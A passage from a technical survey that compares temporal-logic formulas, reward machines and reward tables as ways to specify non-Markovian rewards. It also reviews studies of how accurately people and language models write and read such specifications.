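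A hierarchy saves states by reusing machines, so it is usually smaller than the flat version when the machines at one height make more calls than there are machines at the height below. If every machine has two states and a single edge that calls the machine below, a hierarchy of height h has 2h states, while the flat version has only two. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also find that agents learn the harder tasks faster with a hierarchy, and that an algorithm can infer some hierarchies even though it cannot infer their flat versions.

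### One task in several encodings

The ten-machine task is an a followed by a b, 512 times. The stack records whether each machine is in its first or second half, so in effect it counts the steps in binary. After 700 steps, for instance, the root is in its second call and the machine below it is in its first, which matches the leading digits 1 and 0 of 700 in binary (1010111100).

A symbolic automaton can keep the same count in 11 bits. The lowest bit shows whether the agent needs an a or a b next. Each bit flips when a step succeeds and all lower bits are on, and the count stops when the top bit turns on.

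LTLf has no short formula for this task. A trace that repeats {a}, {b} 512 times completes the task, but one with 511 repetitions does not. By the limit on nesting, every LTLf formula for the task therefore nests at least 511 operators. The same argument on reversed traces rules out short pure-past formulas. The obvious LTLf formula, F(a ∧ X F(b ∧ X F(a ∧ …))), has 4,094 symbols.

| Height h | Hierarchy, states | Symbolic automaton, bits | Flat machine, states | LTLf formula, least nesting | Obvious LTLf formula, symbols |
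|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 33 | 15 | 126 |
| 10 | 30 | 11 | 1,025 | 511 | 4,094 |
| 20 | 60 | 21 | 1,048,577 | 524,287 | 4,194,302 |

All three machines accept the same traces. The formula is about four times as long as the flat machine, but exponentially longer than the hierarchy or the symbolic automaton. Whether the formula or the automaton is shorter therefore depends partly on how one writes the automaton.

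Pure-past formulas can be seen as symbolic automata with restricted updates. Each temporal sub-formula is a bit that a label can set, clear or leave unchanged, but not flip, and the update depends only on the label and the bits of smaller sub-formulas. The 11-bit counter relies on flipping bits, so a pure-past formula needs hundreds of nested operators to express the same count.

A logic can also allow automata inside its formulas. Smith and Vardi (2025), in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, define formulas that can require some stretch of the trace to take a given NFA to an accepting state. They count the NFA's transitions as part of the formula's length, so any task with a small NFA, such as "even length", also has a short formula. An earlier logic used regular expressions instead, which can be exponentially longer than equivalent NFAs. Deciding whether any trace satisfies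 a formula is still PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTLf.

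## From history-dependent rewards to explicit reward tables

A reward table could express the coffee task only once the state included an extra bit for whether the agent has coffee. The same method works for any reward that depends on a limited amount of history. The designer extends the state to include that history, then writes one reward for each entry of the larger table.

### Adding memory to the state

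Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give a small example with two states, s₀ and s₁. The proposition p is false in s₀ and true in s₁. From s₀, one action leads to s₁ with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.5. If the move fails, the agent stays in s₀. From s₁, one action keeps the agent there and the other returns it to s₀. The agent receives a reward only the first time p is true. A reward table over s₀ and s₁ cannot express this, because it has a single entry for the first arrival in s₁ and all later ones.

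One extra bit is enough, recording whether p was true at any earlier moment:

| Environment state | p true earlier? | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | no | 0 |
| s₁ | no | 1 |
| s₀ | yes | 0 |
| s₁ | yes | 0 |

The actions and their probabilities stay the same. After the rewarded state, the agent moves between the last two rows forever. The pure-past formula for the same reward is p ∧ ¬Y O p, which has six symbols.

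*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) defines when such an extended process is equivalent to the original. Each extended state must belong to one original state. For each original transition, every extended version of its starting state must have exactly one matching transition, with the same probability. Matching histories must earn the same rewards. Under these conditions, an optimal policy for the extended process is also optimal for the original task, provided the agent updates its memory as it goes.

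If a reward machine already exists, its states can serve as the memory. The resulting process, called the product, has one state for each pair of an environment state and a machine state. In the notation of *RM-VLM* (2026), rewards that depend on history when defined over the environment's states S depend only on the current step when defined over S × U, where U is the set of machine states.

### The table for repeat-of-last

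In an example grid of 100 cells, each cell has one of the eight labels that three propositions allow. The agent has four deterministic moves, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the trace so far satisfies the repeat-of-last task.

The formula has 27 symbols, and the reward machine has 256 states, one for each possible set of labels seen so far. The product has 100 × 256 = 25,600 states, so a table with one entry per state and move has 102,400 entries. An entry is 1 if the label of the cell the move leads to is in the state's set, and 0 otherwise.

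Many of these entries are for situations that cannot occur. The set always contains the label of the agent's current cell, which rules out half the sets for each cell and leaves at most 51,200 entries. The layout can rule out far more. Suppose a 10 by 10 grid is divided into eight vertical bands, each with its own label, where the two leftmost bands are two columns wide and the others are one. An agent that starts in the leftmost band must cross the bands in order, so the set always contains the labels of the first k bands for some k, and the agent is in one of those bands. That leaves 20 + 40 + 50 + 60 + 70 + 80 + 90 + 100 = 510 states and 2,040 entries.

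The repeat-of-first task has a formula of the same length but a much smaller table, because a machine with 2ⁿ + 2 states is enough:

| Task on the 100-cell grid | Formula, symbols | Machine, states | Table, entries before removing unreachable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-of-first, n = 3 | 27 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Repeat-of-last, n = 3 | 27 | 256 | 102,400 |
| Repeat-of-first, n = 4 | 35 | 18 | 7,200 |
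| Repeat-of-last, n = 4 | 35 | 65,536 | 26,214,400 |

The table also doesn't specify how the memory changes. For repeat-of-last with n = 3, this means the machine's 256 × 8 = 2,048 transitions must be given separately. The table fits only one grid, and doubling the number of cells doubles its length but leaves the formula and the machine unchanged.

### How much history to keep

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wrote each reward as a pure-past formula paired with a number. At each moment the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true. They mainly aimed to keep as little history as possible, since the usual methods for computing a policy slow down as the number of states grows.

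The translation uses regression, which computes what must have been true one moment earlier for a formula to be true now. For example, the reward formula q ∧ Y Y p gives a reward when q holds now and p held two moments ago. If q is true in the current state, regression gives Y p, and a second step gives p. If q is false, regression gives "false", because nothing in the past could make the formula true.

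With two propositions there are four environment states. Recording both Y p and Y Y p in every state would give 16 extended states, but the construction of Bacchus and colleagues needs only 12 when every state can follow every other. The two states where q is false need only two versions each, because no reward is due there and Y Y p has no effect on later rewards. The two states where q is true need four versions each.

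If the reward formulas have total length L, each environment state needs at most 2ᴸ versions. Some short formulas need exponentially many. For example, Yⁿ p has n + 1 symbols but requires 2ⁿ versions, because each of the last n values of p determines a later reward.

There are two ways to get a small process from such formulas. The simpler one records whether each sub-formula is true and then merges equivalent states. Merging takes time polynomial in the size of the unmerged process and works as it does for finite automata. The algorithm groups states by their output, then repeatedly splits any group whose members lead to different groups on the same input, until no group splits. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) applies this to a machine that recognises the digit sequences 010 and 110. The first digit makes no difference, so the seven states reduce to four.

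The other way is to use regression beforehand to find which sub-formulas matter in which states, and then build only the versions needed. This preparation can take exponentially many rounds and produce sets of formulas that are doubly exponential in size.

A year later, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997), in *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, stopped trying to minimise the number of states. They add at most one yes/no variable per temporal operator and describe by a small decision tree how each variable changes. For the formula O(p S (q ∨ Y r)), three variables are enough:

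- t₁ records whether the whole formula was true a moment ago;
- t₂ records whether p S (q ∨ Y r) was true a moment ago;
- t₃ records whether r was true a moment ago.

The reward is then due when q ∨ t₃ ∨ (p ∧ t₂) ∨ t₁ holds. This is a symbolic automaton, so its description stays short.

The translation is crude because it gives every environment state the same variables, whether or not they are needed there. In the 12-state example it would produce all 16 combinations. Bacchus and colleagues rely on the planning program to make up for this. The program stores policies as decision trees too, and it can leave out a variable where its value makes no difference. Suppose a robot earns a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order, but bad weather makes any delivery too risky. The best policy in bad weather then doesn't depend on when the order came, so the program can drop that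 information in those states. A method that fixes the history in advance has to keep it, because some other policy might use it.

### Formula progression

Thiébaux and colleagues designed a third translation for planning programs that search forward from the initial state and build only the part of the process they visit. It uses formula progression, which rewrites a future formula after each label as the condition that the remaining labels must satisfy. This is the one-step method for building an automaton, applied only to the labels that the search encounters.

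To specify rewards, they add the symbol $, which means "the agent receives the reward now". "Reward only the first success" becomes

¬p W (p ∧ $)

where W is the weak "until". At each moment the program first progresses the formula as if $ were false. If the result is "false", the formula can hold only if the agent receives the reward now, so the program pays it and progresses the formula again with $ true.

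In the two-state example, while p is false, the formula progresses to itself and no reward is given. When p first becomes true, both sides of W fail if $ is false, so the program gives the reward, making $ true. The formula then progresses to "true", which never requires another reward. An extended state is a pair of an environment state and a remaining formula, so two environment states and two remaining formulas again give four extended states.

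Formulas with $ can also describe rewards that no one could give on time. For example, X p → $ requires a reward now if p will be true at the next moment. With such a formula, the program may give no reward and then find at the next moment that the formula has become "false". It then stops with an error and reports the history that caused it.

Progression does not always give the smallest process. Two versions of an environment state are interchangeable if they earn the same rewards on every continuation that the environment allows. Without exploring the environment, a program cannot determine which continuations are possible, so it can merge two versions only if they earn the same rewards on every sequence of states, possible or not. Thiébaux and colleagues call a process with no versions left to merge by this test "blind-minimal", and prove that progression produces one, provided the program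 detects equivalent formulas.

The formula q ∧ Y Y p illustrates the difference in an environment where q can never become true once p is true and q is false. That state can never earn a reward, so a minimal process needs only one version of it. A blind minimal process needs two, because the program must distinguish an arrival one moment ago from an earlier one in case q becomes true. Recording every sub-formula produces three versions. The complete processes have six, seven and eight states respectively.

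### What the experiments found

Thiébaux and colleagues implemented all these translations in one program, NMRDPP. They tested them on randomly generated environments and on four families of hand-made environments, each with n propositions, using a 2.6 GHz computer with 500 MB of memory. Recording every sub-formula was often about ten times slower than preparing by regression. Among the other methods, the type of reward mattered much more than how random the environment was.

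| Reward is due when | Smallest process, relative to the environment | Fastest method | Slowest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁, …, pₙ all hold for the first time | constant factor | added variables, with reachable states computed first | regression |
| p₁, …, pₙ have held one after another from the start | factor proportional to n | progression | added variables |
| p₁, …, pₙ all held n moments ago | factor proportional to 2ⁿ | added variables | regression |

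These results cover the hand-made environments for n up to 12. The number of states did not predict the best method, since adding variables was fastest both where the number of states grew least and where it grew most. In the last row, however, that method ran out of memory for larger n, and the others did not. Progression did best on long sequences because it handles one event at a time. The past-time methods split the formula into sub-formulas, which loses the order of events, and then have to reconstruct it.

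Rewriting a formula in an equivalent form also changed the running times of every method, including progression. The formula Yⁿ(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ) has 3n − 1 symbols, while the equivalent Yⁿ p₁ ∧ … ∧ Yⁿ pₙ has n² + 2n − 1 symbols and n times as many temporal sub-formulas. For n = 5, the two formulas have 14 and 34 symbols.

One experiment contradicted the earlier claim that regression gives a minimal process. Each of the n formulas Y p₁, …, Y pₙ carried the same reward. Progression multiplied the number of environment states by at most three, while regression multiplied it by a factor that grew linearly with n. In the test environment where each action switches one proposition on or off, for example, the previous state had one fewer true proposition, one more or the same number, so only three rewards are possible in any given state. Regression produces more states because it also records which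 proposition changed, although that has no effect on any reward.

The largest test was an elevator-scheduling problem that gave extra rewards for services such as non-stop travel and keeping some passengers accompanied. Progression was fastest, but no instance had more than seven floors and seven passengers. A planner for the classical version of the problem, which has goals instead of rewards, had already solved instances with 20 passengers and 40 floors on a much slower computer.

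### From automata to products

Later work mostly replaced these special translations with standard automata. In *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards*, Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) build a DFA for each reward formula, minimise it, and form the product of all the DFAs with the environment. They prove that the product needs no further merging if each DFA is minimal and the accepting states of different formulas remain distinct. Each new reward formula adds one DFA and leaves the rest of the construction unchanged.

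The condition about accepting states matters for the same reason that regression fell short on the formulas Y pᵢ. If several formulas give the same reward and only the total matters, some states of the product can still merge. Brafman and colleagues recommend minimising the automata before planning, because reward formulas are usually small compared with the environment.

In *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2017), Camacho, Chen and colleagues encode the DFAs as extra propositions so that existing planners can use them. Each original step becomes three, in which the agent acts, the automata update, and the agent receives any reward. They triple the time limit and replace the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, with its cube root, so that three new steps discount as much as one old step. The size of the new process is polynomial in the size of the DFAs and,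 in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formulas. They give the same bound for pure-past formulas, but a single exponential is enough for those.

Recent papers report the same bottleneck. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) builds one automaton for each agent's LTLf goal and states that constructing it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (2026) notes that reward machines built from LTL formulas have the same worst-case construction time, and describes progression as another way to track a task.

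*Good-for-MDP State Reduction for Stochastic LTL Planning* (Weinhuber, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of states in automata for tasks over infinite traces. These automata are nondeterministic, but the agent can make their choices itself without lowering its best chance of success. For formulas of the form GF φ, where a finite beginning of the trace is enough to establish φ, the paper constructs an automaton of singly exponential size, whereas the general construction is doubly exponential.

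The product then has extra actions as well as extra states, because the agent picks both a move and one of the automaton's choices. If the automaton has up to k choices on a label, the table can have k times as many entries for each pair of states. Weinhuber and colleagues also use automata that make these choices at random, so the product needs no extra actions. These automata accept each trace with probability 0 or 1.

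Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, build monitors for a version of LTLf in which formulas have truth values between 0 and 1. They prove that the number of monitor states grows only linearly with the size of the formula, but the reward table can still be large. The monitor's next state does not depend on the label, and registers store the history as numbers, such as the largest value a proposition has had so far. The reward depends on these registers, but the paper's product pairs environment states with monitor states and leaves the registers out. A table would have to include the register values in its states, and there can be infinitely many of them.

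### Why most tables have no short description

For some small tasks the table is the shorter description. In another example by Thiébaux and colleagues, an agent flips or tilts a coin. It earns 5 for the first heads and 1 each time it gets heads, heads, tails in a row. The two past formulas have 15 symbols in total, plus the two reward amounts. The smallest extended process has six states, so a table with one reward per state has six entries. Attaching rewards to transitions reduces the process to four states, but the result of a flip is random, so the table needs an entry for each combination of state, action and next side of the coin, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 entries.

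Most large reward tables have no short formula, by the same kind of counting argument used for two-state automata in the previous section. If an environment has 10,000 states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, there are 2^10,000 possible reward tables. Fourteen propositions are enough to tell the states apart, since 2^14 = 16,384. Together with ¬, ∧, ∨, ↔, true, X, U, F and G, they make an alphabet of 23 symbols. Brackets aren't needed if each operator is written before its arguments.

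There are fewer than 2^9,952 strings of up to 2,200 symbols over this alphabet, so fewer than one pattern in 10¹⁴ has a formula that short. The same limit applies to automata, hierarchies of reward machines and every other notation, because b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ patterns. Most patterns therefore need about 10,000 bits in any notation, and a table of zeros and ones uses exactly 10,000.

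A formula of 2,200 symbols can hold about as much information as a table of 10,000 entries, because each symbol carries about 4.5 bits and each entry only one. The obvious formula, which lists the rewarded states, is much longer than the lower bound. It takes about 35 symbols per state, or about 175,000 symbols for 5,000 rewarded states.

Many reward tables can describe the same task, and Camacho and colleagues use this fact to help planners. They assign each automaton state a value that increases as the task progresses, then add rewards for moving to states of higher value and penalties for moving back. This changes many table entries but not the optimal policies. In a problem where an agent had to pass twelve courses in a permitted order, the best of five planner configurations succeeded in 2 of 30 runs without these extra rewards. With them, all five succeeded in at least 29.

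Counting policies instead of tables avoids this objection. With four moves in each of 10,000 states, there are 4^10,000 policies. Each is the only optimal policy for the table that gives a reward of 1 for the move the policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Most of these policies need about 20,000 bits to describe, whichever table induces them.

The more serious objection is that people do not choose tasks at random. A reward for reaching one particular state can be written as a formula of at most 41 symbols, even if it spells out all fourteen propositions. The repeat-of-last table has 102,400 entries, but its formula has only 27 symbols. Counting shows that tables with such short formulas are extremely rare among all possible tables, but the tasks people write down may well come mostly from this small group.

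Tables have a clearer advantage when the rewards are arbitrary numbers. Suppose a robot's reward in each of 10,000 cells is minus the battery charge it was measured to use there. For a fixed choice of m formulas, each paired with a number, the possible rewards form a space of at most m dimensions. There are only finitely many essentially different choices of formulas over 10,000 states, so if m is below 10,000, all these spaces together cover a negligible part of the 10,000-dimensional space of tables. Almost every table of exact real numbers therefore needs as many numbers as it has entries, and a list is the simplest way to store them. A shorter description is possible only if the measurements follow a pattern or rounding is acceptable.

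A reader can also check a single table entry without understanding the rest. The formula that Artale and colleagues printed for repeat-of-last, without "X true", wrongly accepts every trace that ends in an empty label. In the table for the 100-cell grid, this would put a 1 in every entry for a move into an unlabelled cell. Any such entry for an agent that has never been in an unlabelled cell would reveal the error, because the correct value is 0. However, a correct entry is no evidence that the others are correct, and checking all 102,400 at one per second would take more than 28 hours.

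## Whether a shorter specification is easier for people to check

The differences in size suggest an argument for giving people formulas to check:

1. Checking a specification means predicting which behaviours it accepts and comparing them with the behaviours one wants.
2. People can read only a limited amount with care.
3. A formula is shorter than the automaton or the reward table for the same task.
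4. A formula is therefore easier to check.

Formulas are shorter for many tasks, but for "a then b, 512 times", a hierarchy of reward machines is much shorter. How much a person can read matters at the extremes, since nobody could look through the 131,071 states of the repeat-of-last DFA for n = 4.

The argument also assumes that a longer specification makes prediction harder. People who recommend temporal logic as readable have rarely tested whether others can read it. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. Three of them cited social science research to support the claim, and none had asked anyone but its authors to interpret a specification.

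### Short formulas that people misread

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying mistakes in LTL after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist introduced the logic incorrectly, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They ran four rounds over two years. In the first, 90 students in a logic course answered questions and made up new ones, and the researchers kept those that exposed the most confusion. A year later, 57 students took a 19-question test about a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. They judged whether a trace satisfied a formula in nine questions, translated a formula into English in five, and wrote a formula to match an English sentence in five. In the third round, 29 researchers who already knew LTL, most of them from formal methods, answered nine questions each. Finally, 11 students answered similar questions about a locomotive while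 thinking aloud.

| Participants | Errors, formula to English | Errors, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The formulas were short, and one of them, (red U blue) ∧ G red, has six symbols. The students' most common mistake was to misread U. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some moment, but half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 confused U with the weak until, W, which also allows φ to hold forever without ψ. Two of the researchers did the same. Someone who misreads the six-symbol formula this way will conclude that the blue light may stay off, when in fact it must come on.

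A longer formula can help a reader who misunderstands an operator. Some participants wrote (x U y) ∧ F y, in which F y is redundant. Greenman and colleagues treat this as a sign that the writer misunderstood U. But a reader with the same misunderstanding will interpret the longer formula correctly and x U y incorrectly.

Specialists also make mistakes in short formulas. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) discusses the rule "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". With p₁ and p₂ standing for the two activities, the paper points out that F p₁ ∧ F p₂ is well-formed but has the wrong meaning, because it requires both activities and ignores their order. The paper gives ¬p₂ U p₁ as the correct version. However, the rule allows a trace in which neither activity ever happens, and this formula rejects it, so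 the rule needs the weak until, ¬p₂ W p₁.

Another of the test questions asked for a formula meaning that the red light is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first. Twelve students in the second round, three in the fourth and at least two formal-methods researchers answered along the lines of

F(r ∧ X G ¬r)

The formula F (r ∧ X G ¬r) has seven symbols and allows the light to flash one or more times, as long as it eventually stays off. F can be satisfied at the last flash, but the writers seem to have assumed that it had to be satisfied at the first. Over infinite traces, a correct formula for exactly one flash is ¬r U (r ∧ X G ¬r), with nine symbols.

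All the students came from one university course, and none of the participants was supposed to use a program that tests a formula's meaning. Such a program might have caught some of the errors, but Greenman and colleagues note that it would not catch all of them, because a person can build the same misunderstanding into both the formula and the system.

### Predicting everything a specification accepts

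Checking a specification is harder than deciding whether one trace satisfies it, because the reader has to consider every trace that does. Siu and colleagues tested people on this harder task using signal temporal logic (STL), in which conditions compare numbers such as coordinates and each temporal operator applies to a time interval. Each participant saw a map of a capture-the-flag game on a grid and a specification for the blue team's plans, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. The 62 participants included members of the public and people recruited from formal-methods research groups, and each judged 30 cases.

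In the study by Siu and colleagues, participants were right in 45% of cases on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33%. The specifications had between 17 and 49 symbols, and participants saw each one as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Neither the number of symbols nor the format made a significant difference. Errors did rise slightly with length, and Siu and colleagues suspect that stronger influences hid the effect of length. The range of lengths was also narrow, so the result does not apply to a comparison between 59 symbols and 10³⁸ states.

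Participants were usually right about valid specifications, where every permitted plan would win, and usually wrong about invalid ones, where some permitted plan could lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Such errors are especially serious in a check because they let unsafe specifications pass.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident in both their right and their wrong answers. The other 49 were slightly less confident when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

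In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to counter the habit of stopping after finding one winning plan. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols for a simpler game, in which an agent must reach a target within 30 steps without coming too close to stationary opponents. One group only answered "valid" or "invalid". A second group had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or one losing path before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, and a program told them whether each path met the specification.

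The groups were right in 62%, 66% and 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%, and the differences between them were not significant. The specifications were longer than in the earlier study and the scores were higher, but the game was simpler and there were two possible answers instead of three, so we can't conclude anything about length from the comparison. The exercise may also have been too weak. A losing path proves a specification invalid, but three winning paths do not prove it valid, and a participant who already believed it was valid had no reason to look for a losing one.

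### Comparing notations

Czepa and Zdun (2020), in *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, compared how well people understand LTL, property specification patterns and the Event Processing Language (EPL). The patterns are named phrases with fixed meanings, such as "p₁ precedes p₂", and EPL is a query language for streams of events. In two controlled experiments with 216 participants, each of whom used only one notation, people understood the patterns best, EPL next and LTL least. The differences were statistically significant in both experiments.

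The advantage of EPL over LTL is the more relevant result here because an EPL specification works rather like an automaton. It starts with an initial verdict, and each query changes the verdict when a particular pattern of events occurs. For the rule about activities 1 and 2, the verdict would start as "satisfied so far". Activity 1 would change it to "permanently satisfied", and activity 2 without an earlier activity 1 would change it to "permanently violated". This specification is longer than ¬p₂ W p₁, but it explicitly gives the verdict if neither activity occurs.

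Czepa, Amiri and colleagues found a similar result when they asked 215 students (149 bachelor's and 66 master's) to write compliance rules in one of the same three notations. Rules written with patterns were the most correct overall, though the more advanced students seemed to do equally well with patterns and EPL.

None of these experiments gave people a formula and an automaton for the same task, and none used a reward table. They show that shorter notation is not always easier to understand, but they don't show how well people read state diagrams.

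### What a reader can check in each form

Suppose a designer wants a robot to deliver item 1 and then item 2, but writes F p₁ ∧ F p₂, which allows either order. To catch the mistake, a reader has to notice that nothing connects the two clauses. This takes some practice, but the same way of reading works for longer lists. Each new item adds one clause, which the reader can check without rereading the others, so the brevity of formulas is an advantage when the requirements are independent.

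The DFA has four states: nothing delivered, only item 1, only item 2, and both. A drawing shows two routes from the first state to the last, and one of them delivers item 2 first, so the reader can see the mistake. To test the trace {p₂}, {p₁}, the reader follows two arrows and has to remember only the current state. Testing a trace remains easy in a large automaton, since a trace of four labels visits at most five states, however many the automaton has. But a large automaton is hard to take in as a whole. With ten items, there are 1,024 states and more than three million orders in which the robot could make the deliveries.

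An automaton can also show a choice that is easy to miss in a formula. The DFAs for ¬p₂ U p₁ and ¬p₂ W p₁ have the same three states ("waiting", "cleared" and "broken") and the same transitions. They differ only in whether "waiting" is an accepting state. Anyone who draws the automaton has to decide whether a trace may end in "waiting", a question that so many students overlooked in the formula.

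It is easy to overlook that a reward table leaves out the order of deliveries. On a 10 by 10 grid with four moves, the robot's task has three unfinished stages, so the table has 100 × 3 × 4 = 1,200 entries. If each item has one delivery point away from the walls, eight entries are 1 and the rest are 0. Four of the eight are mistakes because they reward the robot for delivering item 1 last. Someone who checks 100 entries at random has only a 29% chance of seeing any of these four. Checking just the eight non-zero entries would be much quicker, but it would not reveal a missing reward.

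### Named patterns and modular parts

Named patterns are one reply to the misreading of operators. Dwyer and colleagues collected the original set, and *Events in Property Patterns* reports that over 90% of the specifications they gathered fitted one of the patterns. "p₁ precedes p₂" is about as short as ¬p₂ U p₁, but its definition makes p₁ a precondition for p₂, so it allows traces in which neither happens. The saving is greater for rules with a limited scope. "p₁ precedes p₂ between q and r" stands for

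G((q ∧ ¬r ∧ F r) → (¬p₂ U (p₁ ∨ r)))

which has 15 symbols. Specialists have to get the formula right only once, and others can reuse it.

Readers still have to know what each pattern means, and English phrases are ambiguous. "The blue light will turn on" may mean that it is on at some moment (F blue) or that it is off now and comes on later (¬blue ∧ F blue). In the second round of the study by Greenman and colleagues, 18 answers were correct for a reasonable interpretation other than the intended one. *Events in Property Patterns* adds patterns for such changes of value, which removes this ambiguity, but readers then have more definitions to learn.

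People can check a long specification in parts, as with hierarchies of reward machines or long conjunctions, but the whole can be wrong even when each part is right. For example, each clause of F p₁ ∧ F p₂ correctly requires a delivery, but checking the clauses separately doesn't reveal that the formula omits the required order.

One answer to the "exactly one state" question shows the same problem:

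(¬r U r) ∧ F(r → X G ¬r)

Greenman and colleagues explain that the first half requires a moment with the light on, while the second half may be satisfied at a different one. The second half is weaker than that, because an implication is true whenever its left side is false, so any moment with the light off satisfies it. The formula accepts every trace in which the light is on at least once and off at least once.

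A rule in a modular specification can also be short because other rules cover some of the necessary checks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) compares rules written by a person and a language model for when an AI agent may use a tool that retrieves a customer's details. Both were correct, but the person's rule was much shorter. The model's rule included many checks that the rules for other tools already covered. The person's rule is quicker to read, but a reader has to look at the other rules too to confirm that nothing is missing.

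### Formulas written by language models

If a language model writes the formula, people only have to read it, and Greenman and colleagues found that people make fewer errors reading formulas than writing them. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave 15 written requirements to six language models, five times each, and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the formulas were correct. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

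The length of a requirement did not determine how hard it was. One with many propositions gave correct formulas 87% of the time. The two hardest concerned permissions and were short. One of them allows a manual override except under two special conditions, e and h, and only 17% of the formulas for it were correct. A typical wrong answer was

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

where a means that automatic selection is active and p that override is permitted. This grants permission when neither condition holds, but does not withhold it when one does. A trace in which e and p are both always true satisfies the formula and violates the requirement. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that such formulas look plausible, and recommend checking every implication with particular care.

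For 87% to 93% of the requirements, at least one of the model's five attempts was correct, but someone still has to recognise which one. Each formula came with a short explanation from the model, and Newcomb and Ochoa suggest adding a timeline picture from an existing tool. They did not test whether either helps non-experts. An explanation could also make the bias towards "valid" worse, since it gives reasons to accept the formula.

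Some tools ask people to check the translation piece by piece. NL2Spec, which Newcomb and Ochoa describe, shows which part of the formula corresponds to each part of the sentence, so that users can correct one part without rewriting the rest. Checking each part would not reveal the missing order in F p₁ ∧ F p₂, because both parts are correct. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) instead asks users for feedback on the meaning of the complete specification, which requires no knowledge of logic. It also treats the accuracy of the translation and its agreement with the user's intention as separate goals, because the original sentence may need to change.

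*VeriPlan* (2025) verifies a language model's plans using templates for temporal constraints and a model checker, a program that searches a system's possible behaviours for violations. Users don't have to check the plan themselves, but they still need to know whether the constraints express what they want.

### Checking by examples

People can judge a single trace without reading a specification at all. A program can show them a few traces, ask which should count as success, and compare the answers with the formula. Five traces are enough to expose the problems with the two formulas that Czepa, Amiri and colleagues discuss:

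| Trace | Rule: no p₂ without an earlier p₁ | F p₁ ∧ F p₂ | ¬p₂ U p₁ | ¬p₂ W p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p₁}, {p₂} | allowed | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| {p₂}, {p₁} | forbidden | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| {p₁}, {} | allowed | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| {}, {} | allowed | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| {p₁, p₂} | unclear | accepts | accepts | accepts |

The rule is ambiguous for the last trace, because "already" may or may not include the same moment. If it does not, the formula should be ¬p₂ W (p₁ ∧ ¬p₂).

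Most traces would not distinguish these formulas, but the program can search for a trace that satisfies only one of the two. It could generate the alternative formulas from Greenman and colleagues' list of common errors, for example by replacing each U with W. At most k traces are needed to distinguish a formula from k alternatives. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' experiment had to think of their own examples, so the results do not show whether traces chosen in this way would help. To counter the bias towards "valid", Siu and colleagues propose a related method, which is to show people several specifications and ask which one is right.

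No finite set of example traces can distinguish an LTLf formula φ from every formula with a different meaning. Suppose the longest example has L labels. The formula X…X true, with L copies of X, holds exactly on traces with more than L labels, so φ ∨ X…X true agrees with φ on every example but accepts all longer traces. If φ already accepts all longer traces, φ ∧ ¬X…X true agrees with it on the examples and rejects the longer traces. Most people would dismiss such alternatives as absurd, and limiting their length also excludes them. There are only finitely many formulas of up to, say, 30 symbols over a fixed set of propositions, so a finite set of traces can separate φ from all of them that differ from it in meaning, though that set may be very large.

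ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon (2026), in *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples*, ask what happens when the formulas may use only certain operators. A set of labelled examples "uniquely characterizes" a formula if every formula in the permitted class that agrees with all the examples is equivalent to it. With at least two propositions and finite traces, every formula has such a finite set only if the permitted operators all belong to one of these six groups, where "strict F" means "at some later moment":

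- strict F, X, ∧, true;
- F, ∨, true, false;
- F, ¬, true, false;
- F, strict F, X, true;
- X, ¬;
- strict F, ¬.

No group contains U, and none contains both F and ∧, so the list includes neither F p₁ ∧ F p₂ nor ¬p₂ U p₁.

When formulas can combine F and ∧, no finite set of positive and negative examples can single out F(p ∧ q). The alternatives F(p ∧ F(q ∧ F(p ∧ …))) require p, then q, then p, and so on, but allow these to hold at the same moment. Every trace that satisfies F(p ∧ q) also satisfies all the alternatives, because one moment with both p and q is enough for any number of levels. In a trace that violates F(p ∧ q), each level needs a new moment. If the longest negative example has ten moments, an alternative with eleven levels therefore rejects all the negative examples and accepts all the positive ones. It also accepts the eleven-moment trace {p}, {q}, {p}, …, {p}, which F(p ∧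 q) rejects.

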